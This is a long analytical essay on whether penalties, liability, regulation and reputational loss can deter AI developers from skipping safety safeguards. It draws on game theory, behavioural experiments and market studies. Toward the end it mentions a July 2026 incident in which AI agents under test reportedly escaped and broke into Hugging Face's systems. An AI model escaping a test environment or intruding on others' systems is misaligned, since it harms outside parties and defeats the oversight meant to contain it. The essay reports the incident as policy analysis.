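- Suppose a developer's rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Playing SAFE wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Playing UNSAFE wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, s times as fast and with probability 1 − p of keeping it. SAFE does better only if ½ > (1 − p) × s × 1½, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

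If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers choose to be safe without regulation when the risk of disaster is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe but end up unsafe. Below 33%, they do better by all being unsafe, and Han and colleagues argue that regulation would only hinder them. Adding players that start safe and then copy their rival's last move does not change these results, although such players often sustain cooperation in other repeated games.

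The threat of exposure has little effect in a short race. In one example, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps and the income from each step is 4. The prize is worth 100 per step, so an unsafe developer will risk losing the 4. If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and exposure becomes a deterrent. A fine based on current income, such as the EU's 3% of turnover, is also a weak deterrent if the developer expects the prize to be much larger than its income.

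In a later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues add players that always play SAFE and punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher. In practice, a developer might punish a rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. If the punishment stops the unsafe developer completely, safe play wins throughout the range where developers would otherwise be unsafe against their common interest, even if the punisher must stop too. Weaker punishment works in only part of that range.

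This suggests that a penalty should impose a delay on a developer as well as a financial loss. If a court suspended a release for longer than the missing safeguard would have taken to add, the developer could lose the race.

Han and colleagues also warn of over-regulation. When the risk of disaster is low, effective punishment that places little burden on the punisher suppresses fast development that would have made the players better off on average. Rewarding safe developers by speeding them up avoids this problem, but it usually does less to prevent unsafe development when the risk is higher. They therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and punishment when it is clearly high.

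Their warning about over-regulation is hard to apply to frontier AI because they measure welfare by the players' own average payoff. In the running example, the added risk is 1% a year, or about 10% over a ten-year race. This is well below the 33% threshold for a speed advantage of 1.5, so in their model the developers should all skip the safeguard. But the safeguard is meant to prevent harm to everyone else, which that payoff leaves out. Over-regulation is more of a concern where a failure mainly hurts the company that causes it.

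Competition may also be less uniform than in these models. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds much less unsafe development when a few players have many rivals and most have few. Regulators could then influence the whole field by focusing on the companies with the most rivals. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, where a handful of developers all compete with one another, much as in the original game.

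### When everyone shares the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers might not slow down even if a failure could ruin them along with everyone else. He models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both players suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

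Suppose deployment costs $9 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. Let V be the value of the prize. In billions of dollars, the expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: 0.9 × V − 0.1 × 1,000 − 9
- Letting the rival deploy first: −0.1 × 1,000

The expected cost of the catastrophe, $100 billion, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. Deploying first is better whenever the prize exceeds $10 billion, but it makes a profit on average only if the prize exceeds $121 billion. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of $50 billion, for example, a player expects to lose $64 billion by deploying first and $100 billion by letting its rival go first.

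A worse catastrophe would not deter the players from racing. If it cost each player $2 trillion, they would still race for any prize above $10 billion, even though the prize needed for a profit would rise to $232 billion. A worse catastrophe could even speed up the race if each player thought itself the safer one. In the $1 trillion case, a player that estimated its own chance of deploying safely at 92% and its rival's at 90% would see an extra $20 billion of benefit in going first.

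The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway, with the same risk. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the expected loss from waiting would be zero instead of $100 billion, and the full expected loss from a catastrophe would count against deploying. Tan makes this point when he compares the race with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive. He also cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. That study covers the period before a race begins, while Tan's model covers a race already under way. Frontier developers in 2026 are probably in between, since they are already racing but can still influence whether and how carefully their rivals deploy.

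A fine that only the culprit pays does not cancel out, because it appears in the first line and not in the second. But in Tan's model, the fine would have to be $2 trillion, twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, to make a player wait until deployment benefits both players overall. If the culprit could pay only $50 billion, the prize at which players start to race would rise from $10 billion to about $16 billion, far below the $232 billion at which deployment becomes worthwhile for both players together.

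Nobody could collect such a fine after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money beforehand. They would lose it if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe followed. The deposit is therefore a much stronger deterrent than his formula implies, because the formula counts the loss only in the 10% of cases where the system is unsafe. A developer certain to lose $50 billion by deploying without a certificate would not deploy for a prize below about $66 billion.

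Even then, a developer might give up the deposit for a large enough prize. Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for example through an agreement that the winner will pay part of its profits to the loser. In the example above, the loser would need about 48% to remove the incentive to deploy too early. Rivals are unlikely to agree to that unless they are very unsure who will win.

Tan also doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race by itself, because it would leave the prize unchanged. It would help only if it led governments to impose new liabilities or led rivals to share the prize. The Hugging Face break-in has so far led to investigations and a lawsuit, but nothing on that scale.

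### Why liability may need regulation as well

The alternative to a very large penalty after a disaster is to regulate developers beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that bear on the choice. They point in different directions for frontier AI:

- Developers know more about their models than any regulator does. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of safeguards to them.
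- They may be unable to pay for the harm, which favours regulation.
- They may escape being sued, which also favours regulation. In the running example, half of serious failures draw no penalty.
- Administrative costs probably favour liability when failures are rare, because courts have work to do only after a failure, while a regulator has to inspect every year.

Shavell argued in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. He reasoned that regulators lack knowledge of the risks, and that liability is too weak when companies can avoid a lawsuit or cannot pay.

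Ramakrishnan adds that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers, because what they find may become evidence against them. This objection is especially strong for AI because society depends on those same developers to discover what their models can do. Liability may therefore undermine the knowledge that makes it attractive. Legislatures could reduce the problem by imposing extra damages on developers that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or that neglected a precaution a comparable rival had taken. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough, partly because a developer already facing bankruptcy has no reason to fear extra damages.

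Regulation also has problems. Friedman notes that AI develops faster than governments can write rules, and that a rule covering only models above a certain size may miss smaller models that become just as dangerous. This objection is stronger against rules that prescribe particular safeguards than against Ramakrishnan's proposal, which would require developers to investigate and reduce their risks and give officials or independent experts the legal power to check that they had done so. The regulator would not need to know in advance which safeguard was best, but it would need inspectors who could recognize a poor investigation. Ramakrishnan observes that many people with that expertise have worked for the developers and may still own shares in them.

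## How experience lowers the perceived chance of punishment

The calculations so far mostly assume that the developer knows the true odds, which in the running example are a one-in-200 chance each year of a $100 billion penalty for the missing safeguard. A real developer has to estimate that chance, and in nearly every year it will see no penalty. People who read the odds of a rare loss tend to give it too much weight, while people who learn from repeated choices tend to give it too little.

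### Reading the odds and living with them

*Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, but 83% preferred the certain loss. If developers reacted this way, a rare $100 billion penalty would deter them more than Becker's condition implies.

Psychologists call a choice a decision from description when people know the odds only from reading them. People tend to overweight risks described this way, which can explain why they buy insurance. In a decision from experience, people choose repeatedly and see what happens. They then tend to behave as if "it won't happen to me" (Marchiori and Aharon, 2015, *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making*), which may help to explain why most Western countries require drivers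 to buy insurance.

Developers have both kinds of information, such as a legal memo that describes the risk and their own record of quiet years. Marchiori and Aharon point out that neither tendency by itself predicts what people do in that position. In an experiment that Erev and Marx report, experience seems to have outweighed the description. Participants chose 25 times between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble that paid 101 with a probability of 1% and otherwise paid 1. Both options average 2, and the participants had read the exact odds. They took the gamble 55% of the time in the first five rounds, when they saw no results. Once they saw the result of each round, the rate fell to 41%, although the results added no information about the odds. The rare event here was a gain, but people can neglect a rare loss in the same way.

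### Why most developers would never see a penalty

One reason for the neglect is that a short record usually contains no rare events. A developer that skips its safeguard for ten years has a 95% chance of never paying for it, and watching other developers helps less than one might expect. If five developers all skip the safeguard for ten years, there are 50 yearly chances of a penalty, and the chance that none of them pays is

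0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

One developer would have to skip the safeguard for 138 years to have an even chance of paying a penalty at least once. If five developers skipped it, there would be an even chance that at least one of them would pay within about 28 years. Both figures leave out penalties for failures that would have happened even with the safeguard.

These records are accurate on average, but most of them understate the risk. Suppose many developers each skipped the safeguard for ten years and then estimated the yearly chance of a penalty from their own record. About 95% would put it at zero, and the other 5% would put it at one in ten or more. Their estimates would average one in 200, which is the true figure.

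*Influence of an Intermediate Option on the Description-Experience Gap and Information Search* reports a small experiment in which 30 people sampled the results of a risky investment before choosing between it and a safe one. The risky investment had a 20% chance of a bad result. Twenty people happened to see the bad result less often than that, and 16 of them chose the risky investment, compared with three of the other ten.

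People may also neglect a rare loss they have seen if it isn't among the few cases that come to mind. *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) argues that people tend to choose whatever worked best in a small sample of similar past situations. A random sample of five has less than a 10% chance of including an event that happens 2% of the time. For the one-in-200 penalty the chance is 2.5%, so an executive who thinks back over five years will almost always remember five without a penalty.

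Researchers disagree about this second effect. *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* compares people's choices with the frequencies they had seen and finds little evidence that they underweight rare events. On average, people who read that an outcome had a 2.5% chance treated it as if the chance were 16%. Those who learned from samples treated it as 9% to 11%, which is still too high. This overweighting would do little to help deterrence that relies on rare penalties, because most developers would have no penalty in their sample to overweight.

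### A rational learner relaxes too

Some relaxation is reasonable. Suppose a developer is unsure of the yearly chance of a penalty for skipping its safeguard, and a Beta(1, 19) distribution describes its belief. Roughly speaking, it is as confident as if it had seen one penalty in 20 years. Its average estimate is

1 / (1 + 19) = 5%

By Bayes' rule, each year of skipping without a penalty adds one to the second number. After ten such years the belief is Beta(1, 29), and the average estimate is

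1 / (1 + 29) = 3.3%

With a $12 billion penalty, the developer at first expects skipping to cost it $600 million a year, more than the $500 million it would save. After ten years without punishment, it expects to lose only $400 million a year, so skipping looks profitable. If it had watched five developers skip for those ten years without punishment, its estimate of the annual chance of punishment would have fallen to 1.4%, and the expected loss to $171 million a year.

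If a developer keeps a safeguard in place, its own years without a serious failure are almost no evidence of how dangerous it would be to skip that safeguard. It can learn more from rivals that skip the safeguard, provided it knows that they do. Executives may overlook this difference and find any year without a serious failure reassuring.

A rational learner also relaxes less if it started with more evidence. A developer with ten times as much evidence for the same 5% estimate would start at Beta(10, 190), and ten quiet years would lower its estimate only to 4.8%.

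When penalties are rare, a quiet decade is also weak evidence that they never come. Suppose a manager thinks the yearly chance of a penalty is equally likely to be one in 200 or zero. Ten years of skipping without a penalty should raise her confidence in zero only from 50% to 51%, because a quiet decade is likely in both cases. The learner who starts at Beta(1, 19) lowers the estimated risk more because that starting point gives substantial weight to much higher risks, such as 10% a year, and a quiet decade is real evidence against those.

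### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

If people learn from experience, frequent small fines should deter them more than rare large ones that cost the same on average. Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, tested this with 816 students and online participants across four studies. Participants had many chances to earn more by reporting a false result. At first nobody checked, but then the researchers began checking answers at random and fining people for false ones. One group faced frequent small fines and the other rare large ones with the same expected value.

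The frequent small fines reduced cheating more, especially among people who had cheated most before the checks began. According to Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, they still worked better when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance but not how often they would check. The advantage was greater when checks were rarer and disappeared when checks were moderately common. Technion Canada adds that when enforcement reached fewer than 10% of violations, raising that share by a few percentage points drastically reduced violations.

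Roth and colleagues, whose team included Erev, gave their participants a full description of the odds as well as feedback. People played 60 rounds in groups of four. A reckless choice gained 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.22. A responsible choice scored 0, but in the basic game the player could still lose 60 points if anyone else in the group was reckless. The researchers also tried three other versions of the game:

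| Version | What changed | Average result of a reckless choice | Players | Responsible choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | −0.22 | 48 | 9% |
| Alert | Other players' recklessness could not hurt a responsible player | −0.22 | 52 | 9% |
| Always enforce | Every reckless choice cost a further 1.2 points | −1.42 | 52 | 85% |
| Mostly enforce | A reckless choice cost a further 1.2 points 95% of the time and gained an extra 24 otherwise | −0.16 | 48 | 60% |

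In the alert version, players chose the gamble 91% of the time, even though it lost points on average and they could have had a certain 0. In the "mostly enforce" version, fines and bonuses together made recklessness slightly more profitable on average than in the basic game, yet players were responsible far more often, apparently because a reckless choice now lost points in most rounds.

A developer has even less experience of the rare loss than these players did. Over 60 rounds, a player had about a 70% chance of seeing the 60-point loss at least once. A developer in the running example would have to skip its safeguard for about 240 years to have the same chance of paying a penalty.

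Erev and Marx describe a similar result outside the laboratory. Exam supervisors often begin by drawing a seating map, which can later help prove cheating and justify a harsh punishment. Researchers asked supervisors to delay the map and focus on moving students to the front row if they seemed to be looking around. Moving took a student about a minute, but cheating fell.

Penalties that cover only some risks can reduce safety. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) offered people a safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive risky one. A moderate tax made people safer, but too high a tax made them less safe, possibly because they switched to the other risky option. Similarly, a developer penalized for skipping one safeguard could cut back on another.

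### Connecting the penalty to its cause

Even people who receive a penalty may not learn what they did to cause it. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, studied 267 people from 24 countries playing an online game. They earned points by clicking on two planets, but clicks on one of them sometimes attracted pirates who stole points. Each click on that planet had a 10% chance of leading to a 40% loss for about half the players, and a 40% chance of leading to a 10% loss for the rest.

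Players who faced the frequent, mild losses avoided the dangerous planet more. But only 70 of the 267 players worked out for themselves which planet to avoid. Another 126 avoided it once the researchers explained the rule. The remaining 71 largely failed to avoid it even after passing a test on the explanation. All the players disliked losing points, but most of those who failed to learn from the losses had not connected them to their own clicks. Frequent punishment seems to have helped by making that connection easier to notice.

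Another problem with relying on rare penalties for AI failures is that a developer might pay a large penalty and still blame the wrong cause, since a serious failure may have several plausible ones. A public investigation that identified the missing safeguard could help, as the explanation helped the 126 players.

### When the size of the fine matters more

In some experiments, by contrast, severity deters more than frequency. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) asked 139 Australian students to decide 30 times whether to comply with a regulation. She told them the cost of complying, the chance of an inspection and the size of the fine. Raising the fine deterred them more than an equivalent increase in the chance of inspection.

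Risk aversion could explain why Friesen's students responded more to the severity of punishment than to its probability. In a separate test, 83% of them were risk-averse, and Becker's theory predicts that such people respond more to severity. Friesen also describes Block and Gerety's earlier price-fixing experiment, in which students responded more to the size of the fine and prisoners more to the chance of getting caught. Friesen's students also had little opportunity to learn the odds from experience, because the odds and fines varied from one decision to the next.

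Laske's *Essays in Behavorial and Experimental Economics* shows the contrast between description and experience in a single set of experiments. Participants could earn more by sending another player a false message, but they risked an audit and a fine. When they made a single decision, larger fines reduced lying but a higher chance of an audit had no effect. In a repeated version with feedback, the same was true in the first round, but over time participants also began to respond to the chance of an audit.

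Together, these results suggest that a newly announced $100 billion penalty might well frighten developers at first, but would be less likely to keep them careful after years in which nobody paid it.

### Getting a ticket matters more than its size

The best evidence on how people learn from real penalties comes from speed cameras in a suburb of Prague. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2019) followed more than 1.2 million cars for several years. The cameras recorded the speed of every passing car, but drivers got a ticket only if they were at least 14 km/h over the limit. The fine rose from about $40 to $85 at a second, higher threshold.

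Dušek and Traxler compared drivers of cars just below each threshold with drivers of cars just above it. The two groups were probably very similar, so any later difference between them should come from the ticket or the larger fine. A ticket did not raise a driver's future fines or insurance premiums or put their driving licence at risk, so a driver who already knew the odds would have had no reason to change.

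After a ticket, the share of drivers' trips above the speed limit fell from 30% to 20%, and their chance of getting another ticket fell by 70%. A larger fine had little extra effect. In Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*, Traxler said that the size of the fine didn't matter. That slightly overstates the result, because the larger fine had more effect in conditions that favour speeding.

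Most drivers who slowed down after a ticket dropped to just below the speed limit. They could have driven faster without getting another ticket, but they did not learn exactly where the ticket threshold lay. Dušek and Traxler's explanation is that the ticket made drivers more wary of speeding in general, so they experimented too little to find the threshold. The improvement lasted at least two years. In a later study, Dušek and Traxler found no robust evidence that sending tickets faster made drivers slow down more.

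For AI developers, this suggests that a first penalty, even a modest one, might deter more than raising a maximum fine that nobody has paid. California's case against OpenAI might yield $200,000 per defendant if the court counted 80 violations, but its deterrent effect could be larger than that sum suggests. However, the difference between $40 and $85 is trivial for most drivers, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of raising a fine from $200,000 to $20 billion. Drivers who often speed past a camera can also expect a ticket fairly soon, whereas most developers in the running example would never receive a penalty.

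### Whether companies learn in the same way

Nearly all these experiments study individuals making small decisions alone. A frontier developer has lawyers and risk officers whose job is to describe dangers the company has never experienced. They can write down that skipping a safeguard carries a one-in-200 chance of a $100 billion penalty, and that estimate will still be on record after ten quiet years. A board that reviews it regularly might stay at least as cautious as people who have only read the odds.

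The players in Roth and colleagues' game had the odds in writing and mostly ignored them. Managers who skip a test and release a model on time see the benefit immediately. If nothing goes wrong after several releases, they can cite that record against a risk officer's warning. The warning is also easier to dismiss in AI than in an established industry, because nobody has enough data to show that the odds are one in 200 rather than one in 2,000.

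Many companies may not have accurate information about their risk of punishment. *How to Punish a Corporation*, by van Rooij and Fine, reports research showing that corporate offenders do not recognize major cases and do not know how authorities enforce the law or how likely or severe punishment is. Frontier developers are probably better informed, since there are few of them and cases against them make the news.

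Companies that follow enforcement may notice that large fines often go unpaid. According to van Rooij and Fine, several US agencies collected well under half of the fines they imposed, and the Department of Justice collected only 4%. A developer that expected to pay 4% of a $100 billion fine would treat it as a $4 billion fine.

Data on American mines broadly agree with the experiments. *Regulation enforcement* (Gmeiner, 2022) studied the threat of inspections and penalties from 2004 to 2009. Higher penalties did not make mines safer while inspection rates stayed the same, but accidents fell significantly when inspections also increased. Gmeiner did not test more inspections at the old penalties, so the higher fines may still have contributed.

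A study of water pollution by Shimshack and Ward, which Friesen cites, found that fines deterred plants more than inspections did. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the study measured fines by whether any firm had received one in the previous 12 months, so the result may show that companies respond to seeing a real penalty rather than to a higher maximum fine.

The wider research gives less support to deterrence of any kind. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined published and unpublished studies of how laws, inspections and sanctions affect corporate offending. According to van Rooij and Fine, its analysis of 116 studies found no consistent deterrent effect from punishment, and the evidence on inspections was too mixed to support a clear conclusion. The effects were even weaker in newer and better-designed studies. These findings weaken the argument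 that more frequent penalties would be enough, as well as the argument for larger ones. Van Rooij and Fine suggest that inspections and punishment in those studies may have been too infrequent to reach the level at which deterrence begins.

Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) are more optimistic in *What Works?*, where they calculated 80 estimates of deterrent effects from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently, for both companies and individuals. The researchers think regular inspections combined with cooperation or education may have a substantial effect.

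The research organization 3ie gives a low confidence rating to the more encouraging review, by Schell-Busey and colleagues, and a high one to the review by Simpson and colleagues. The two reviews are not independent, since all four people who wrote the later one also worked on the earlier one. Schell-Busey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers define corporate crime inconsistently. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praises their diligence but notes that most of the tests in their analysis have limits.

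The reviews found no reliable deterrent effect across very different offences and industries, but this does not show that penalties fail to deter companies. The mine data are more specific and support frequent inspections, but they come from an industry where accidents and inspections are common. A penalty as rare as the one in the running example would be almost impossible to test directly, because a researcher following five developers that all skipped the safeguard would have to wait about 28 years for a 50% chance of seeing one penalty.

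## Loss of reputation as a penalty

Customers, investors and engineers can abandon a developer within days of a failure, and no statute caps the loss. Whether the threat of this loss restrains a developer depends on how often outsiders learn of unsafe conduct and whether they have any reason to respond.

### When a reputation is worth protecting

Economists model reputation as a repeated game. A firm deals with customers year after year and can make extra money in any year by cutting corners. If customers find out, they no longer expect quality and stop paying for it. The firm behaves well if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the gain from cheating today.

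Let R be the extra profit that a good reputation earns each year and x the chance that a year's cheating comes to light. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar received next year. If customers never forgive, a lost reputation costs δR + δ²R + δ³R and so on, which adds up to δR / (1 − δ). With b as the yearly saving from cheating, the firm behaves well if

b < x × δ × R / (1 − δ)

At a discount rate of 10%, δ is about 0.91 and δ / (1 − δ) is 10. If customers could always see whether the developer in the running example had its safeguard in place, a reputation worth just over $50 million a year would outweigh the $500 million saving. But if they find out only through a serious failure, x is 1% and the reputation must be worth more than $5 billion a year. If they blame the developer for only half of such failures, the figure rises to $10 billion a year. That stream of profit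 is worth $100 billion today, the same as the fine Becker's condition requires.

A reputation must be worth even more to deter unsafe development if customers eventually forgive a failure. If they came back after three years, it would have to be worth about $40 billion a year. But if customers never forgive, a careful developer may also lose its reputation through bad luck, so it has less reason to protect it.

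### Why reputations wear away

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player that meets a new short-lived player in each period. The long-lived player can represent a firm, and the short-lived players its customers. The table gives the payoffs in the paper's example, with the firm's payoff listed first.

| | Customer trusts the firm | Customer is wary |
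|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm is careless | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always earns 1 more by being careless, so in a single meeting it would be careless, the customer would be wary, and each would get 1. But customers think the firm might be a committed type that is always careful. They cannot see its conduct, only a result that is good more often when the firm has been careful. Earlier theory had shown that a sufficiently patient firm can use this belief to earn almost 2 on average. Cripps and colleagues prove that if the firm is in fact an ordinary profit-maximizer, its customers will almost surely learn this eventually.

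In this model, being trusted weakens the firm's incentive to be careful. Once customers are nearly certain that the firm is committed to being careful, a single bad result barely changes their minds, so an occasional careless act does the firm almost no harm. The firm is therefore careless from time to time, and the bad results accumulate until customers recognize that it isn't committed.

The same weakness appears in the running example. If the yearly chance of a serious failure is 1% with the safeguard and 2% without it, customers who are 99% sure that a developer uses the safeguard will still be 98% sure after one failure. Customers who are only 50% sure will drop to 33%. A first failure therefore does the least damage to the developer with the best reputation.

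Eventual discovery does not help when failures are this rare. If the developer always skipped the safeguard, its record would take more than 1,000 years on average to lower customers' confidence from 99% to 50%. In practice, the developer could keep an undeserved reputation indefinitely.

The result requires that any outcome be possible whatever the firm does, so that no single failure proves carelessness. It also requires that customers can infer the firm's conduct from a long enough run of outcomes, and that the firm would not choose to be careful in a one-off encounter. If customers could see conduct directly, a single careless act would expose the firm, and the fear of exposure could sustain its reputation permanently. A developer can come closest to this by letting outsiders check that the safeguard is running.

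Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations also need something to renew customers' doubt, such as a chance that the firm's character changes. If new leadership could make a careful developer careless, customers would never become so sure of it that they ignored a failure. But Dilmé and Garrett observe that models of sellers whose character can change often allow self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a seller may have no reason to invest in quality because buyers believe it never will.

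### When customers see only the recent past

Customers rarely know a firm's full history. Liu and Skrzypacz's *Limited Records and Reputation* models customers who see exactly what a firm did, but only over the last K periods. A firm that has cheated can therefore wait until customers can no longer see the evidence.

Trust then returns gradually, even while the record still shows that the firm is an opportunist. Customers deal with it because they expect it to keep repairing its record for a while. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. Customers who know about the past benefit from the good behaviour, but the firm later cheats customers who see a clean record and cannot tell it from an honest firm. Unlike the reputations that Cripps and colleagues study, these reputations can be rebuilt after they collapse.

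AI customers have a harder task, because they usually see a developer's failures but not its conduct. With the same annual risks of 1% and 2%, a developer that uses the safeguard has a 95% chance of a clean five-year record, and one that skips it has a 90% chance, so the record hardly distinguishes them. Over 50 years the chances are 61% and 36%, but AI customers don't have 50 years of relevant history to consult.

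When customers can see a firm's past conduct, a longer record is not always better for them. Pei (2024) analyses a class of reputation games in which each customer sees how many times the firm took each action over the last K periods. Customers are sure to do about as well as possible only if K is below a certain cutoff, because a longer record weakens their incentive to punish the firm. A patient firm can secure almost the full value of a good reputation however long the record is.

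### Reputations that members share

People often judge a company by its industry, or an employee by the company. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993) models a group with three kinds of member: some never cheat, some always do, and opportunists weigh the gain from cheating against the loss of future trust. A trading partner may learn that a member has cheated before, but otherwise has to judge the member by the group.

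In the simplest version, this chance, x, is the same however often the member has cheated. Provided that partners trust members with clean records, an opportunist stays honest if

G < x × δ × λ × L

where G is the gain from cheating once, L is the income lost in a period when the partner knows about the past, and λ is the chance of still being in the group next period. (The formula has no division by 1 − δ because an opportunist who starts cheating continues, and so collects G every period too.) For example, let G be 10, L be 50, δ be 0.9, x be 50% and λ be 80%. The right-hand side is 18, so honesty pays. Halving either the chance of exposure or the chance of staying brings it down to 9, and the opportunist cheats.

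A single bad episode can permanently damage a group's reputation. If a temporary temptation leads every opportunist to cheat once, they will keep cheating afterwards because their records are already spoiled. Partners cannot tell how long anyone has been in the group, so they suspect newcomers too. With the numbers above, if suspicion would last at least four periods, a newcomer does better by cheating from the start than by waiting for trust to return. The next generation faces the same suspicion and makes the same choice, so the group's bad reputation persists after the original cheaters have left.

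A brief crackdown may fail for the same reason. If suspicion would last at least five periods in this example, one period of forced honesty still leaves newcomers waiting too long for it to lift, so they cheat as soon as the crackdown ends. Tirole presents this failure as an example, not a general law.

He applies the same reasoning to a firm whose customers do not know which employee made the product. Customers pay according to the firm's average quality, the staff share the income, and the firm dismisses anyone it catches doing poor work. A firm with a good reputation can pay its staff enough to make them fear dismissal, but a firm with a bad reputation cannot, so its staff keep cutting corners. After a period of lax management, normal turnover may never restore quality, and the firm may have to replace everyone, including the honest workers, to recover. This suggests that an AI developer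 with a damaged safety culture would not necessarily recover when the executives responsible left.

Loss of reputation also deters less if the public cannot tell one developer from another. If a $100 billion loss of business fell equally on five developers, the one at fault would bear $20 billion. With a 1 in 200 chance of such a failure each year, its expected loss would be $100 million a year, a fifth of what it saves. As under Friedman's plan for shared liability, the other four would have a reason to restrain it but might not see what it was doing.

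### Who punishes whom

Researchers estimate reputational penalties from how share prices move when bad news breaks. They use the usual relationship between a company's shares and the market to predict how the shares would have moved without the news, and treat any extra fall as the effect of the news. They then subtract fines, damages and other legal costs. If the news reduces a company's value by $3 billion and the company expects to pay $1 billion in legal costs, its estimated reputational loss is $2 billion.

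The UK offers unusually clean evidence. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied sanctions by the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and early 2011. In that period the authorities normally announced nothing until they had finished a case and fixed the penalty, and investors almost never sued, so investors learned about the misconduct and its full legal cost on the same day. Armour and colleagues kept 40 of an initial 341 cases, after excluding those against individuals and unlisted companies and those in which news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain or other events could have moved the price.

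Over three days around the announcement, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68% relative to the market. Losses were about nine times the financial penalties. In the 26 cases where misconduct harmed customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable products, the average fall was 2.62%. But in the 14 cases where it harmed third parties, for example through weak controls on money laundering, shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%.

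The likely explanation is self-interest. A customer who hears that a bank misled other customers learns something about how it may treat him, but he learns much less from hearing that it failed to report transactions properly. The size of the fine did not affect the reputational loss, and larger firms lost proportionately less. Armour and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that investors were only reacting to the profits the firm would lose by stopping the misconduct.

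Pollution also usually harms outsiders, and the evidence is similar. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violators lost significant market value, but about as much as their legal penalties. Companies with larger legal penalties also lost more value. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law, rather than reputation, mainly disciplines polluters. A summary of their paper by Mirova, an asset manager, published under the same title, gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the original result. In newer data, they found smaller falls in value and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

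A VoxEU column on the UK research argues that regulators should therefore impose much greater penalties for harm to third parties. This matters for AI because many victims of a serious failure would have had no dealings with the developer. A cyberattack could hit any organization on the internet, and a pandemic could reach people who had never used an AI model.

A 2.62% fall, as in the UK figures, would cost a developer worth $1 trillion about $26 billion. Even if every serious failure became public, the missing safeguard would add only $262 million a year to the developer's expected reputational loss, just over half of the saving. If investors ignored harm to outsiders, the missing safeguard would add almost nothing.

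However, both studies cover ordinary misconduct, and the UK comparison includes only 14 cases of harm to third parties, none of them a disaster. A large AI failure could also make customers worry about being harmed themselves. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a stranger's systems, a business that lets similar agents work inside its own network has reason to worry. California's claim that OpenAI misled people about safety may have a similar effect, because it raises doubts about whether customers can trust the company, even though the attack was on an outsider.

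### OpenAI's business after July 2026

Hugging Face suffered the July break-in as the target of agents under test, not as a customer, so the market studies would predict a small reputational penalty for OpenAI. OpenAI's reported revenue shows no obvious sign of one. On 13 August, a month after the break-in, The Business Times article *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put annualized revenue above $40 billion. On 29 September, the Axios article *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion.

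These revenue reports rely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters about the later one. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a 75% increase in under seven weeks is very rapid. Even if both are right, they cannot show that the incident cost OpenAI no revenue. Demand for AI was already growing quickly, and OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Without the incident, revenue might have risen by $35 billion, for example, instead of $30 billion.

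User numbers would be harder still to interpret. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes has little reason to leave over a break-in at another company, so the total could rise even as more cautious customers leave. Businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to sensitive systems would be the most informative group, particularly those that delayed a contract or demanded stricter terms.

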